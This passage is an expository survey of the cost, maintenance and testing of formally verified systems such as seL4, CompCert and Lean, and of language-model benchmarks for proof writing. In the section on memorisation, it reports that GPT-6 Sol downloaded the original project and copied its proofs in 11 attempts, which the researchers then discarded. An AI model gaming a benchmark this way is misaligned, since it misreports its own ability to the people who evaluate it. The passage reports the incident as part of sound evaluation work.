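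In a mailing-list message, *seL4 kernel is formally verified*, Heiser (2009) called verification "out of the question" for any kernel that is not a microkernel. If proof effort grows with the square of code size, a kernel 100 times the size of seL4 would need 10,000 times the effort, or 110,000 person-years. Heiser expected programs running on top of a verified kernel to be easier to verify, because the kernel isolates them from one another.

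BilbyFs offers some evidence for this. Its developers divided it into modules and wrote it in Cogent, a language whose compiler produces C code and a proof that the C is a correct translation. In *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), Heiser reports 0.6 person-years per thousand lines, compared with 1.4 for seL4. But the verified part of BilbyFs was less than a fifth the size of seL4, and the square rule predicts less effort per line for any smaller program. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the reduction came from Cogent or the modular design.

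### Cost per line

Klein and colleagues put the cost of seL4 at $362 per line of code. That figure covers the kernel, its correctness proof and the general tools, and implies about $140,000 per person-year. Without the tools, the cost would be about $220 per line. They forecast $127 per line for a similar new kernel.

Heiser compared seL4 with Pistachio, an unverified L4 kernel developed in similar circumstances, and estimated that Pistachio had cost a half to a third as much. Pistachio took about six person-years. seL4 took nearly four times as much work if its tools are included, so the estimate fits only if they are left out.

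The other alternative was conventional high-assurance development. Green Hills, a company that sells a high-assurance kernel, had estimated that this cost about $1,000 per line from design to certification. Klein and colleagues cite the same figure as a rule of thumb for the second-highest level of the Common Criteria, an international security certification scheme. On these numbers, seL4 cost roughly a third as much per line and came with stronger evidence, since even the highest Common Criteria level does not require a formal proof connecting the code to the design.

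These comparisons leave out several costs:

- The Green Hills figure includes evaluation and certification, and the seL4 figure does not. A customer who needed a certificate would have to pay for both on top of the proof.
- The Pistachio figure omits later debugging, which makes Pistachio look cheaper than it was. On the other hand, its developers experimented less with the design and had already built an earlier kernel.
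- The seL4 figure omits maintenance and the security proofs, which cost another $78 per line.

The choice of baseline also explains why the seL4 group's estimates of the added cost of verification differ. A standard cost-estimation program predicts four person-years for an ordinary kernel of seL4's size. In 2014, Klein and colleagues compared this with the eight they forecast for a new verified kernel and said verification doubled the cost. In 2017, Klein and colleagues gave a factor of five, which matches the ratio of the 20 person-years actually spent on the proof and tools to the predicted four. Someone else had written that verification multiplied costs by 25. Toby thought this might come from comparing the old total of 25 person-years with the one person-year a simple, unverified kernel might take.

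### Keeping the proof up to date

Every change to a verified program may break its proof. De Millo and colleagues had predicted in 1979 that proving a modified program would be no easier than proving the original. The seL4 team's experience, as Klein and colleagues recorded it, shows that this depends on the change:

| Change to seL4 | Time to design and write | Time to repair the proof |
|---|---|---|
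| Small local optimisation | About 1 day | 2–3 days |
| New system call that combines several existing ones | 1 day | Less than a quarter of a person-month |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Several person-months | 1.5–2 person-years |
| Single-use capabilities for replying to messages | – | About 1 person-year |

The third change altered 12 per cent of the existing Haskell code and added another 37 per cent. The old invariants needed only minor adjustments, but the new features introduced many new invariants that every operation in the kernel had to preserve. Repairing the proof took about a third as long as all the previous verification work.

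The fourth change affected less than 5 per cent of the code. It added reply capabilities, each of which lets a program answer a message once and is deleted by the kernel immediately afterwards. The kernel had previously created and deleted capabilities only under tightly controlled conditions. Now it did so in the middle of sending a message, where some of those conditions did not hold. The team had to change existing invariants and prove them again for the whole kernel. The number of invariants a change affects is therefore a better guide to the proof effort than the number of lines it changes.

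The team automatically rechecks all the proofs after each code change to see exactly which parts have broken. Kernel developers try out new ideas on a separate copy and discuss them with the verification team before adding them to the main one. The proof sometimes saves work, as when knowing the invariants let a developer shorten an optimisation from about 20 lines to one. Developers also no longer spend time fixing bugs in the verified C code, and bug fixing is a large part of ordinary maintenance.

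Moving seL4 to a new type of processor means adapting its proofs too. In 2014, the kernel ran on Intel's x86 processors, but without a proof. In 2017, Klein and colleagues described the proof for the 64-bit x86 version as close to completion. The three-year gap doesn't show how much work the proof took, since the team was also doing other things. Moving CompCert and its proof to Arm took about six weeks.

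The size of the proofs also makes them hard to work with. By 2017, seL4's proofs had passed 600,000 lines, while the average project in Isabelle's archive had about 4,700. Bourke, Daum and colleagues report in *Challenges and Experiences in Managing Large-Scale Proofs* that the seL4 and Verisoft teams struggled to find their way around the proofs, waited too long for the prover to check each edit, and had trouble reorganising old material. Bourke and colleagues built Levity, a tool that automatically moves lemmas to the files where they belong. Klein's 2016 slides, *Proof Engineering*, still listed difficult long-term maintenance among the reasons why verification was too expensive.

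Researchers have studied proof maintenance less than the writing of new proofs. Klein and colleagues called maintenance arguably the more important subject, because by 2017 the team had maintained seL4 for more than twice as long as it had taken to build and verify. They suggested estimating the effort a change would require from the number of lemmas that mention the affected functions, but had not tested this. People did all of this maintenance, but AI agents have since begun to repair proofs after code changes.

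### The projects that did not finish

Nearly all these figures come from projects that succeeded. The most prominent exception is Verisoft XT, the successor to Verisoft, which set out to verify Microsoft's commercial hypervisor, Hyper-V. Hyper-V had about 100,000 lines of code, more than ten times as many as seL4, and ran on several processor cores at once. The project used VCC, an automated verifier for concurrent C programs.

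According to Klein and colleagues, the Hyper-V verification project eventually abandoned the full proof. Its researchers instead demonstrated some of the techniques on a small, idealised "baby hypervisor". They also made progress on the theory of multicore machines and on verifying how a hypervisor manages memory. But the project produced no figure for the cost of a complete proof.

The survey by Huang and colleagues nevertheless lists Hyper-V among its verified systems, with 105,000 lines of code, 1.5 person-years of effort and functional correctness as one of the properties. If the Hyper-V team had verified all of that code in that time, it would have worked about 100 times as fast as the seL4 team, so the entry makes sense only as a record of partial work.

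The VFiasco project and its successor, Robin, also stopped early. They tried to verify kernels written in C++ and produced a precise model of much of the language, but did not verify any substantial part of a kernel.

Surveys tend to miss such cases. Huang and colleagues started with 65 candidates and kept the 32 that met their criteria, which required a system to be verified and in use. Eight of the 32 have no effort figure, and the rest range from a quarter of a person-year for a conference-management system to 250 person-years for software at the Sizewell B nuclear power station. The productivity studies have a similar bias because they can measure only the lemmas that someone managed to prove. A manager who budgets from these records is assuming that the new project will succeed.

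## What testing and use of verified systems revealed

If a proof is sound and its assumptions hold, testing cannot find a fault in what it covers. People who test a verified system are therefore looking for faults in everything the proof left to trust. Those faults can be in four places:

- the specification, including every assumption written into the theorem;
- unverified code that runs alongside the verified code;
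- the model of the hardware or environment, which may omit something that real machines do;
- the checker and the scripts that run it.

### Random programs against CompCert

Csmith tests compilers by generating random C programs, each of which ends by printing a checksum of its global variables. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) compiled each program with several compilers and compared the checksums. A compiler whose checksum differed from the rest was probably wrong, so they didn't need to know the correct checksum in advance.

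This works only if each program has a single correct result. C has 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, such as following a null pointer, and 52 more cases in which the compiler may choose what happens. Csmith analyses each piece of code before adding it to a program and discards any that could lead to either. It also inserts runtime checks, for example to keep array indexes within bounds.

In three years the team reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the other major open-source compiler. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently miscompiled others.

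CompCert was one of the 11. Its first wrong answer came from a function that returned the value of `-1 <= (1 && x)`. In C, `1 && x` is either 0 or 1, so the comparison is always true and the function should return 1. CompCert 1.6 returned 0 on PowerPC because it compared the two numbers as unsigned integers instead of signed ones, which turned −1 into 4,294,967,295 and made the comparison false.

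This bug and five others like it were in the front end, which turns C source code into the first verified language. Leroy had listed that part as unverified in 2009. In response to the bug reports, CompCert's developers extended the proof to cover such conversions.

Two more bugs came from the model of PowerPC assembly language. CompCert produced an instruction to reserve 44,432 bytes of stack, but the instruction's 16-bit field cannot go beyond 32,768. The model set no limit, so the proof was valid for an instruction that no real processor has. The assembler rejected it, so users would have seen an error message instead of running a wrong program. The team also made CompCert itself crash a handful of times. Its theorem allows this because it covers only successful compilations.

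The team then spent about six CPU-years testing CompCert and found no wrong code from its verified passes. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler tested in which Csmith found no wrong-code errors. This is fairly strong evidence, because the team had designed Csmith to test optimisation passes and had found bugs in those passes in all the other compilers. But Csmith's programs contained no floating-point numbers, strings, unions, recursion or function pointers, so the result doesn't show how well CompCert handles those.

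Later problems also arose around the edges of the proof. CompCert's release notes for July 2023 still list fixes to the unverified front end.

### Three verified distributed systems

A distributed system runs on several computers, any of which can fail while the others keep running. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three verified distributed systems for *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). Two of these, IronFleet and Verdi, keep copies of a service on several servers so that it survives a crash. The third, Chapar, is a key-value store in which anyone who sees an update should also see the earlier updates it depends on. The team read the code and specifications, and ran the systems while a tool duplicated network packets, cut disk writes short and made system calls fail.

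The team found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the shim, a thin layer of mostly unverified code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk. Three were in the verification tools and two in specifications. The team also searched for bugs in the protocols the servers use to coordinate, which are common in mature unverified systems, but found none.

Nine of the 11 shim-layer bugs could crash or hang a server, and one of those nine could also lose data. After every 1,000 events, Verdi saved a snapshot of its state and emptied its log of recent events. It erased the old snapshot before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between destroyed both. Verdi's recovery code had no proof against this kind of mistake, unlike verified file systems such as FSCQ.

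One of the 11 bugs involved code generated from a verified function. When a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, this function called itself once for each missing request and ran out of stack memory. Fonseca and colleagues classified this as a shim-layer bug, but it fits better under the environment model because the proof assumed unlimited memory.

The specification bug in IronFleet was a missing requirement that the server ignore repeated requests. A network can deliver the same request twice, and IronFleet's server included code to ignore the second copy. Fonseca and colleagues disabled that code by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. With that change, a client's request to add 1 to a counter might have added 2. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the gap and did not consider this guarantee part of the property they had claimed.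 They added a comment to the source code to make this clear. The other specification bug was in Chapar, where a check in an example client could never fail because the condition it tested was already true at that point.

Two of the three tool bugs could make IronFleet's verification framework accept incorrect programs. Incompatible libraries triggered one, and a signal from the operating system triggered the other.

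Nearly all these faults were in a few hundred lines at the boundary of the verified code, which makes thorough testing practical. The researchers built a toolkit that tests only this boundary, and it detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

### Unverified code beside a proof

In 2018, researchers tested FSCQ and Yxv6 with two tools, Ace and CrashMonkey. Ace generates short sequences of file operations. CrashMonkey runs each sequence and simulates a power failure just after a call to make data permanent. It then lets the file system recover and compares the files with a correct copy.

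The two verified file systems were run through only the 300 shortest tests, which take about a minute. FSCQ lost file data that a program had saved with fdatasync. The cause was an optimisation in the unverified code that connects FSCQ's Haskell program to C, and the developers fixed it. Longer runs, with up to 3.37 million tests for each file system, exposed ten new bugs in btrfs and F2FS, two unverified Linux file systems.

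Yxv6 passed its 300 tests, but this adds little evidence beyond its proof, because the testing tools never simulate a crash in the middle of an operation or reorder disk writes. Those are the cases that make crash safety hard to achieve.

The 2026 essay *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a larger search for bugs in lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib that AI agents had written and verified in Lean. The tester removed the theorems and documentation so that a Claude agent would not learn that the code had a proof and give up. Over about 19 hours, the agent ran 16 fuzzers, programs that feed unusual inputs to software and watch for crashes. After 105.8 million runs, it had found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code but two faults in code the proof did not cover.

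The first was in the code that reads ZIP archives, which no theorem covered. This code read a compressed file's size from the archive's header and requested that much memory without checking the size. A 156-byte archive whose header listed a size of several exabytes could crash the program.

The second was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To create an array of n bytes, the runtime requested 24 + n bytes, including 24 for a header. Sums of 64-bit numbers wrap around to zero at 2^64, so for n = 2^64 − 1 the result was 23. The runtime then received 23 bytes but treated the array as having room for 2^64 − 1, so reading a file into it could overwrite other data. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 at the time.

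Only the 24 largest of the 2^64 possible sizes cause this overflow, so testing sizes at random would almost certainly never find it. Fuzzers do better because they try extreme values.

A single failure proves that a gap exists, but a search that finds none can only limit how common faults are likely to be. If a fault appears in a fraction p of random tests, the chance that n independent tests all miss it is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. If the 105.8 million runs had been independent random tests, they would have shown with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one such input in 35 million triggers a fault. That would be reassuring about accidents but not about attacks, because attackers choose their inputs.

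### A theorem that assumed the bug away

SP1 Hypercube runs a program and produces a short cryptographic proof of the result, which others can check without rerunning the program. It represents each processor instruction by a set of equations. In October 2025 its developer, Succinct Labs, announced that it and the security firm Nethermind had used Lean to verify the equations for 62 instructions against the official definition of RISC-V.

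*On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) reports that SP1 nevertheless failed two of 64 standard RISC-V tests. One failure involved an instruction that SP1 had never supported. The other involved JALR, which adds two numbers, sets the last bit of the sum to zero and jumps to the resulting address. SP1 did not set the last bit to zero. If the sum was 1001, a correct processor would jump to address 1000, but SP1 kept 1001, rejected it because it was not divisible by four, and crashed without producing a proof. An attacker could not have used this to fake a result, but could perhaps have blocked a service by submitting a valid program. Succinct fixed the bug in its next release.

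Lean had correctly accepted the theorem about JALR, but the theorem assumed that the sum was divisible by four before the last bit was cleared, which excluded the inputs on which SP1 failed. In addition, the verification was meant to show only that SP1 accepts no incorrect step, not that it accepts every correct one.

Alex Hicks then had an AI agent list the assumptions and conclusion of every theorem and compare them with the RISC-V standard. This revealed further problems:

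- One theorem was vacuous. Because of a copying mistake, it assumed that the same value was both 0 and 1. The equations themselves were correct, and the repaired theorem was easy to prove.
- Two specifications described loading one byte, although the instructions load two or four.
- Three instructions had no theorem, and the proofs for six others relied on unfinished lemmas.

By Gunton's final count, 51 of the 62 instructions had complete and correct proofs. Carefully reading the theorem statements was enough to find the other 11.

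### A false proof that Lean accepted

The Collatz conjecture is that repeatedly halving a number when it is even, and multiplying it by three and adding one when it is odd, always leads to 1. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" made with AI assistance. Lean accepted it, as did nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust.

The disproof exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, the small core that checks every proof. Lean's creator explains the bug in a post of 1 August, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026). The kernel builds auxiliary definitions for certain nested data types, such as a tree in which each node holds a list of smaller trees. If a type had a parameter that its definition never used, that parameter disappeared before the kernel checked it. An invalid expression hidden there could be used to prove False, from which every other statement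 follows. Three days after Kumar's publication, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False, and Lean's developers had a fix an hour later.

Nanoda did check the parameter, but the copy Kumar used was a week old and had an unrelated bug, which the false proof also exploited. An ordinary user is unlikely to trigger the kernel bug by accident, because doing so requires code that bypasses Lean's usual front end.

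This was one of several such bugs that summer. Six days before the fix, Lean had released a patch for a different kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean, 2026). Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to find more. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike of such bugs in Lean and other proof assistants after years with very few. Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit one without being asked to.

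People disagree about how much a second checker helps. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) knew of no case of a second checker catching an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda had caught all the bugs Selsam found. That supports using a second checker, although Selsam found the bugs by searching for them, not because the two checkers had disagreed about someone's proof. Paulson, who created Isabelle, favours keeping more of a prover outside its kernel, but acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too.

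Lean's developers have since added a verified checker, con-leche. Its proof shows that everything it accepts is true in a model built from set theory, provided that set theory is consistent. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under Breitner's supervision. Users must still trust the official kernel, which checked that proof, and the compiler and runtime that turn con-leche into a working program. To reduce the reliance on Lean's compiler and runtime, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. Running both versions helps because Rust's runtime is unlikely to have the same bug as Lean's.

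The array overflow showed that this risk is real. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, describes another fault outside the kernel, in a function that extracts part of a text. The fault made a nonsensical proof appear on screen as successfully checked.

### Where the faults were

The table sorts the faults described so far, except compiler crashes and unfinished proofs. The JALR bug is under "Specification" because an assumption in the theorem hid it. For Lean's kernel, the table counts only the bugs Kumar and Hulin found.

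| Target | Specification | Unverified code | Hardware or environment model | Checker and scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert, tested with Csmith | 0 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar | 2 | 10 | 1 | 3 |
| FSCQ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| lean-zip | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| SP1 Hypercube | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lean's kernel | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

More than half of these faults were in unverified code, but the searches were more likely to find faults there. A fuzzer detects a crash immediately but cannot detect that a specification omits something users need. People found most of the specification faults by reading theorems or by changing a program and verifying it again. The low count of hardware faults is also misleading, because none of these tests checked for information leaking through the processor.

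### Timing leaks and processor flaws in seL4

seL4's confidentiality theorem covers only what an observer can see in the model, which includes the contents of registers and memory but not how long an instruction takes.

Real instructions take different amounts of time because of caches, which hold copies of recently used memory so that the processor can read it faster. Suppose a cache has two slots, and a spy program and its victim take turns on the processor:

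1. The spy reads its own data until the data fills both slots.
2. The victim reads one address if a secret bit is 0 and another if it is 1. The first address uses slot A and the second uses slot B, so the victim's data replaces the spy's in one of them.
3. The spy reads its own data again and times each read. The slower read shows which slot the victim used, and so reveals the bit.

A spy program's registers and memory can be the same for either value of a secret bit until the program reads a clock. Nothing has leaked in the model, so the theorem is true even though the spy program learns the secret. Ruling this out would require a model that includes time and caches, and hardware that lets the kernel clear or divide everything that programs share.

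The theorem doesn't cover hardware flaws because it assumes that the hardware works as its manual describes. In January 2018, researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw in many Intel processors. These chips could read a protected address before they finished checking whether the program had permission. They then discarded the result, but traces remained in the cache, and a program could recover the kernel's data by timing its own reads, even if the kernel's code was correct. Rowhammer violates the assumption that memory changes only when something writes to it. In some memory chips, rapidly and repeatedly reading one row can flip bits in the next. Checking seL4's machine code doesn't help with either flaw, because that check also relies on a model of the processor.

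### A helicopter, cars and airliners

The best-known field test of seL4 was part of HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA to make vehicles harder to hack. One of the vehicles was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Engineers put seL4 on its mission computer to separate critical software from less trusted parts, including a Linux system. During a flight in 2017, with a safety pilot on board, the test team attacked the computer through its camera software and with malware from a USB stick. The attacks disabled some subsystems but did not affect the flight.

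Most of the helicopter's software was unverified. The test showed that a verified kernel can contain a successful attack on an unverified program, as seL4's designers intended. A more skilled team with more time might still have defeated the kernel's protection.

Heiser wrote in 2026 that seL4 was in use in security- and safety-critical systems. The Chinese carmaker NIO, for example, uses it in its vehicle operating system, SkyOS.

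In March 2026, CompCert qualified for use on a new onboard computer for the ATR 42 and ATR 72, two regional airliners. AbsInt, which sells CompCert, did the qualification work with guidance from Airbus. The applicable aviation standards were DO-178C for onboard software, DO-333 for formal methods and DO-330 for software tools.

Under these standards, developers must collect evidence for a long list of objectives. A certification credit lets them count the use of a qualified tool as part of that evidence. According to the CompCert project, CompCert's qualification was the first to let developers of critical avionics software claim such credit for using a compiler. It came 18 years after CompCert's first public release, and the project called it "a huge effort". AbsInt still had to convince a certification authority, even though CompCert had a machine-checked proof.

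### Why Amazon chose lighter methods

ShardStore, the program that stores data on individual machines in Amazon's S3 cloud storage service, has more than 40,000 lines of Rust. At VeriBetrKV's ratio of seven lines of proof to one of code, a full proof would run to about 280,000 lines. Amazon's engineers explained in 2021 that they had decided against one because a full-time team was constantly adding features, which kept changing both the code and its specification. They also wanted checks that ran automatically and that engineers without training in formal methods could maintain. The group knew what proof involved, since it included Bornholt, one of the developers of Yggdrasil.

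The engineers wrote small working models of ShardStore's components in Rust and used them as specifications. For example, a simple table in memory can model a complicated index on disk. A test program applies the same random sequence of operations to the model and the real component and compares the results. Other tests simulate crashes and check that no data that should have survived is lost. To test concurrency, the engineers used tools that run the same code many times with its threads interleaved differently.

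These methods stopped 16 bugs from reaching customers, including subtle faults in crash recovery and concurrency. Engineers who were not specialists in formal methods later extended the models to cover new features. Finding these bugs made the checks worth running, but random tests can miss rare faults, so the number of bugs they missed is unknown.

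## Benchmark experiments: language models on the old proofs

Verified systems come with tens of thousands of lemmas whose proofs a machine has already checked. To test a language model on one of these lemmas, researchers delete the proof, give the model the statement, and have the proof assistant or verifier check the model's proof. Nobody has to grade the answers, and the deleted proof shows that the lemma can be proved. The test software only has to stop the model from changing the statement or leaving a placeholder such as Isabelle's "sorry".

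### How a model finds a proof

*ProofCoder* (Afonso, Lynce and colleagues, 2026) follows an agent through a small Rocq proof about a loop over an array. The agent may assume that every element before position i, and element i itself, fits in a 32-bit integer. It must prove that element j fits for any j ≤ i.

The agent first applied the fact about earlier elements to j. That left the goal j < i, which it could not prove because it knew only that j ≤ i. It went back and split the proof into two cases. If j < i, the fact about earlier elements applies. If j = i, the goal is that element i lies between −2,147,483,648 and 2,147,483,647, but the known fact uses a defined term, `is_sint32`. The agent looked up the definition and substituted it for the term, and a solver for integer arithmetic finished the proof. An earlier agent, AutoRocq, found the same two cases and looked up the same definition,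 but never substituted it and ran out of budget.

Most systems repeat a similar cycle:

1. Retrieve definitions and lemmas that may be relevant.
2. Propose the next step, or a whole proof.
3. Run the checker, which returns the remaining goals or an error message.
4. If the step failed, repair it or go back to an earlier point.
5. Call a conventional solver on what remains.

In ProofCoder, the model decides when to do each of these. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for seL4 in which a fixed program makes those decisions and a small language model only suggests proof steps. In each round, the program picks up to five unfinished proofs and requests 128 possible next steps for each from the model. Isabelle tries them all. If a step names a lemma that doesn't exist, the program substitutes real lemmas with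 similar names.

The program then drops duplicates and any goal for which it finds a counterexample, since nobody can prove a false goal. For one theorem about overflow in machine arithmetic, the model generated 8,445 steps, and this filter removed almost three quarters of them.

To choose which unfinished proofs to continue, the program uses the probabilities p1, …, pn that the model gave to the n steps so far. The score is

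(log p1 + … + log pn) / n.

Dividing by n stops the program from always preferring short proofs. An unfinished proof with two steps of probability 0.5 each scores −0.69. That ranks it above a proof with a single step of probability 0.4, which scores −0.92, even though the two steps together have a probability of only 0.25.

If the search fails, the program passes the 16 best unfinished proofs to Sledgehammer, an Isabelle tool that selects possibly relevant lemmas and calls several automatic provers.

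### Results on seL4

An early system, Selene (2024), used GPT-4 to prove 27 per cent of 340 seL4 theorems. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, trained a much smaller model on seL4 proofs with an explanation attached to each step. Their AutoReal-Prover proved 341 of 660 theorems (52 per cent) with up to 256 attempts at each, and 37 per cent with five attempts.

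*PROMISE* (Ahn, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) searches the existing seL4 proofs for points where the goal looked similar to the current one, and shows a language model how those proofs continued, without any training by the team. Another team, He and colleagues, trained their model on about 26,000 seL4 theorems and tested it on others.

| System | Model | Theorems tested | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selene, 2024 | GPT-4 | 340 | 27% |
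| AutoReal-Prover, February 2026 | Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion parameters, further trained | 660 | 52% |
| PROMISE, April 2026 | Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion parameters | 223 | 54% |
| He and colleagues, July 2026 | Mistral, 7 billion parameters, further trained | about 2,800 | 78% |

Each group in the table chose its own theorems and gave its model different help, so the rising scores may not reflect steady progress. Zhang and colleagues supplied the definitions and lemmas that the human proof had used. On a subset of 105 theorems, their trained model proved 57 with this help and only 24 without it. Selene's method also scored very differently when He and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o on their own theorems, proving under 6 per cent of them.

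Comparisons on the same theorems are more reliable. Ahn and colleagues rebuilt Selene and gave it the same model as PROMISE. The rebuilt version proved 48 of the 223 theorems with 30 attempts at each, while PROMISE proved 120 with about 30 requests to the model per theorem. In a similar comparison by He and colleagues, Sledgehammer, an existing Isabelle tool, proved 40 per cent of the theorems on its own, and the team's new system proved nearly twice as many.

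Most of these successes were short proofs. In the study by He and colleagues, the success rate fell steadily as the human proof got longer, to around 20 per cent for proofs of more than ten lines. The system proved 78 per cent of the theorems, but these accounted for only 36 per cent of the lines of human proof. Since effort on seL4 was roughly proportional to proof length, 36 per cent is probably closer to the share of work saved.

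He and colleagues also report that their system reduces the effort of writing proofs by about 80 per cent. They measured this by how much of each human proof the system had to be given before it could finish the rest. But they weighted every theorem equally, so a one-line proof counted as much as a hundred-line proof. The 78 per cent of theorems that the system proved without help therefore account for nearly all of the 80 per cent. Even when given the first nine tenths of each human proof, the system could finish only 86 per cent of them.

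The system tried 7.8 million steps on 241 of the theorems it failed to prove. Isabelle rejected 70 per cent of these steps, most often because they named a lemma that did not exist.

None of these systems let a frontier model work as an agent. He et al. gave one three-step theorem to Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, and both failed, even after several rounds of error messages. But this was a single theorem, and the models invented lemmas that an agent could have checked for in the seL4 files.

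### FSCQ, CompCert and Iris

Results on Rocq projects began at a similar level. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which older language models, such as GPT-4o, proved 38 per cent of a sample of theorems from FSCQ.

For CompCert, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, collected these earlier results:

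- Proverbot9001 (2020) proved 19 per cent of 501 theorems without help from a solver.
- COPRA (2024) proved 48 per cent of 118 theorems selected from those 501.
- Rango (2025) proved 32 per cent of 10,396 theorems from a dozen projects, one of which was CompCert.

Kan and colleagues then tried a general coding agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7, and let the model choose its method. Their software, Aria, checks each attempt, returns the error and the open goal, and allows up to 30 retries. It stops any step that runs longer than 300 seconds.

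Aria proved all 4,257 lemmas in the four core modules of Iris, the framework behind Perennial and the xv6 proof, 79 per cent at the first attempt. The run took about 380 hours of model time, or just over five minutes per lemma. Aria also proved all 217 lemmas taken from a safety proof of Rust's standard libraries, and all 318 in a library about regular languages, where Rango had proved about one in eight.

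Long proofs were less of an obstacle than in the seL4 experiments. Opus 4.7 wrote correct proofs of more than 200 lines, but the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 often failed on proofs longer than about 50 lines. Kan and colleagues did not test seL4, so these results don't show how Aria would do there.

### Success and cost on eight Rust systems

Yang and colleagues took the 849 tasks in VeruSAGE-Bench from eight systems verified with Verus, including an operating system, a page table, a memory allocator and a controller for computer clusters. Each task is a single file containing one function or lemma and every definition it needs. The files average about 950 lines, of which about 500 are specification. The original developers wrote an average of 54 lines of proof per task.

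The researchers tested most models both in a general coding agent with access to Verus and in an agent they had built for Verus, in which a planner chooses among more than 16 specialised helpers. The times and costs below are averages per task for the general agent.

| Model | Proved, general agent | Proved, Verus agent | Minutes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 17% | 41% | 3.3 | $0.80 |
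| GPT-5 | 50% | 56% | 3.7 | $1.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | 58% | 9.2 | $6.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 67% | 7.2 | $5.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 94% | – | 15.3 | $13.70 |

The specialised agent helped the weaker models and held back the stronger ones, which fits Kan and colleagues' experience with Aria. The stronger models still depended on the verifier, Verus. Sonnet 4.5 got only 3 per cent of its proofs right at the first attempt and usually ran Verus many times.

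At these prices, running Opus 4.5 on all 849 tasks costs about $11,600, less than a tenth of the cost of one person-year on the seL4 project. But Yang and colleagues doubted that developers would pay tens or hundreds of dollars each time a function changes.

The machine-written proofs were also longer. When Sonnet 4.5 succeeded, it added a median of 24 lines, compared with 9 for the human developers. In one of its proofs, 16 lines were unnecessary because Verus could derive the result from a single lemma. Such padding makes a proof harder to read for anyone who later has to repair it.

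### Could the models have remembered the proofs?

Most of the original proofs have been public for years, so they may have been in the models' training data. An agent with internet access can also look them up. In *SeVerus*, Silva, Afonso and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-6 Sol had downloaded the original project and copied its proofs in 11 attempts. They discarded those results and ran the experiment again without internet access.

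Researchers usually check for memorisation by comparing the models' proofs with the human ones. Zhang and colleagues found that 94 per cent of AutoReal-Prover's successful proofs differed from the human versions. In VeruSAGE-Bench, the lines that Sonnet 4.5 added had a median overlap of 6.5 per cent with the human lines. These comparisons rule out wholesale copying, but a model could still reproduce the main idea of a memorised proof in a different form.

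Unpublished proofs are a better test. Yang and colleagues received the code of the Atmosphere operating system before its developers released it. Opus 4.5 proved 93 per cent of the 157 Atmosphere tasks and Sonnet 4.5 proved 83 per cent, almost the same as on the whole benchmark. Opus 4.5 therefore probably didn't need to have seen the answers to get its high score.

Kan and colleagues tried something similar with 72 lemmas not yet proved in the unfinished Lean version of Iris. Aria proved them all. However, the Rocq version already contained proofs of the same mathematics, so the model may have been translating proofs from its training data. Agents can translate on a large scale. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes using coding agents to port CompCert to Lean in six weeks.

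### Taking away the lemmas

In all these tests, people had already decided what to prove. They had usually also broken the main theorem into lemmas small enough to prove one at a time, and finding those lemmas is a large part of the work.

Silva and colleagues give the example of a function that checks whether a list is in increasing order and contains no value more than twice. The code only looks for three equal values in a row, so its proof needs a lemma that each value occurs at most twice in a sorted list without three equal neighbours. That lemma depends on others, including one that a value's count in two joined lists is the sum of its counts in each. The human proof used 17 helper lemmas.

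Yang and colleagues removed such lemmas from the 460 tasks whose human proofs had used them. Opus 4.5's success rate fell only from 92 to 87 per cent, but the average cost rose to $52 per task. On Anvil, the cluster controller, Opus 4.5 proved only 41 per cent of the tasks without the lemmas, at $96 each. The human proofs of Anvil often strengthen an invariant until every step of the system preserves it, and the models struggled to find these stronger invariants.

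SeVerus turns each main theorem or function into a series of levels that give the agent less and less of the original proof. At level 1, the agent must prove one lemma and can use the rest of the proof. Later levels remove more proofs and then whole lemmas, until the agent has only the program and its specification. Silva and colleagues tested GPT-6 Sol on 60 such series from six projects, with limits of $5 and four hours per attempt.

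GPT-6 Sol reached the end of 52 series but reliably solved only 35 per cent of all levels. The two figures differ so much because a few series are very long. The ten series from Anvil have 981 levels, 894 of them in a single series. GPT-6 Sol completed the other nine, which have 87 levels, but reached only level 23 of the long one. That makes 110 of the 981 levels, or 11 per cent.

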